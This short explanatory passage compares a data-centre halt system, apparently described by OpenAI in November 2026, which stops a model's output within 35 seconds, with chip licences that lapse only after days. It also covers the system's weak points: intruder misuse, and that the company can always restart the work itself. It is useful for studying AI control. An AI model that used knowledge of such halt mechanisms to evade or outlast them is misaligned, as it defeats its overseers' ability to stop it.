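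When the danger comes from an AI model rather than from the company running it, the data centre can stop the work without new chip features. OpenAI described such a system in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026. A central control can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, whereas chips with seven-day licences might run for most of a week after the issuer stopped renewing the licences. An intruder could misuse the system to interrupt OpenAI's work, but OpenAI could restart the work without waiting for an outside signature. Because the company can restart the work itself, the system is useless against a company that has decided not to stop.
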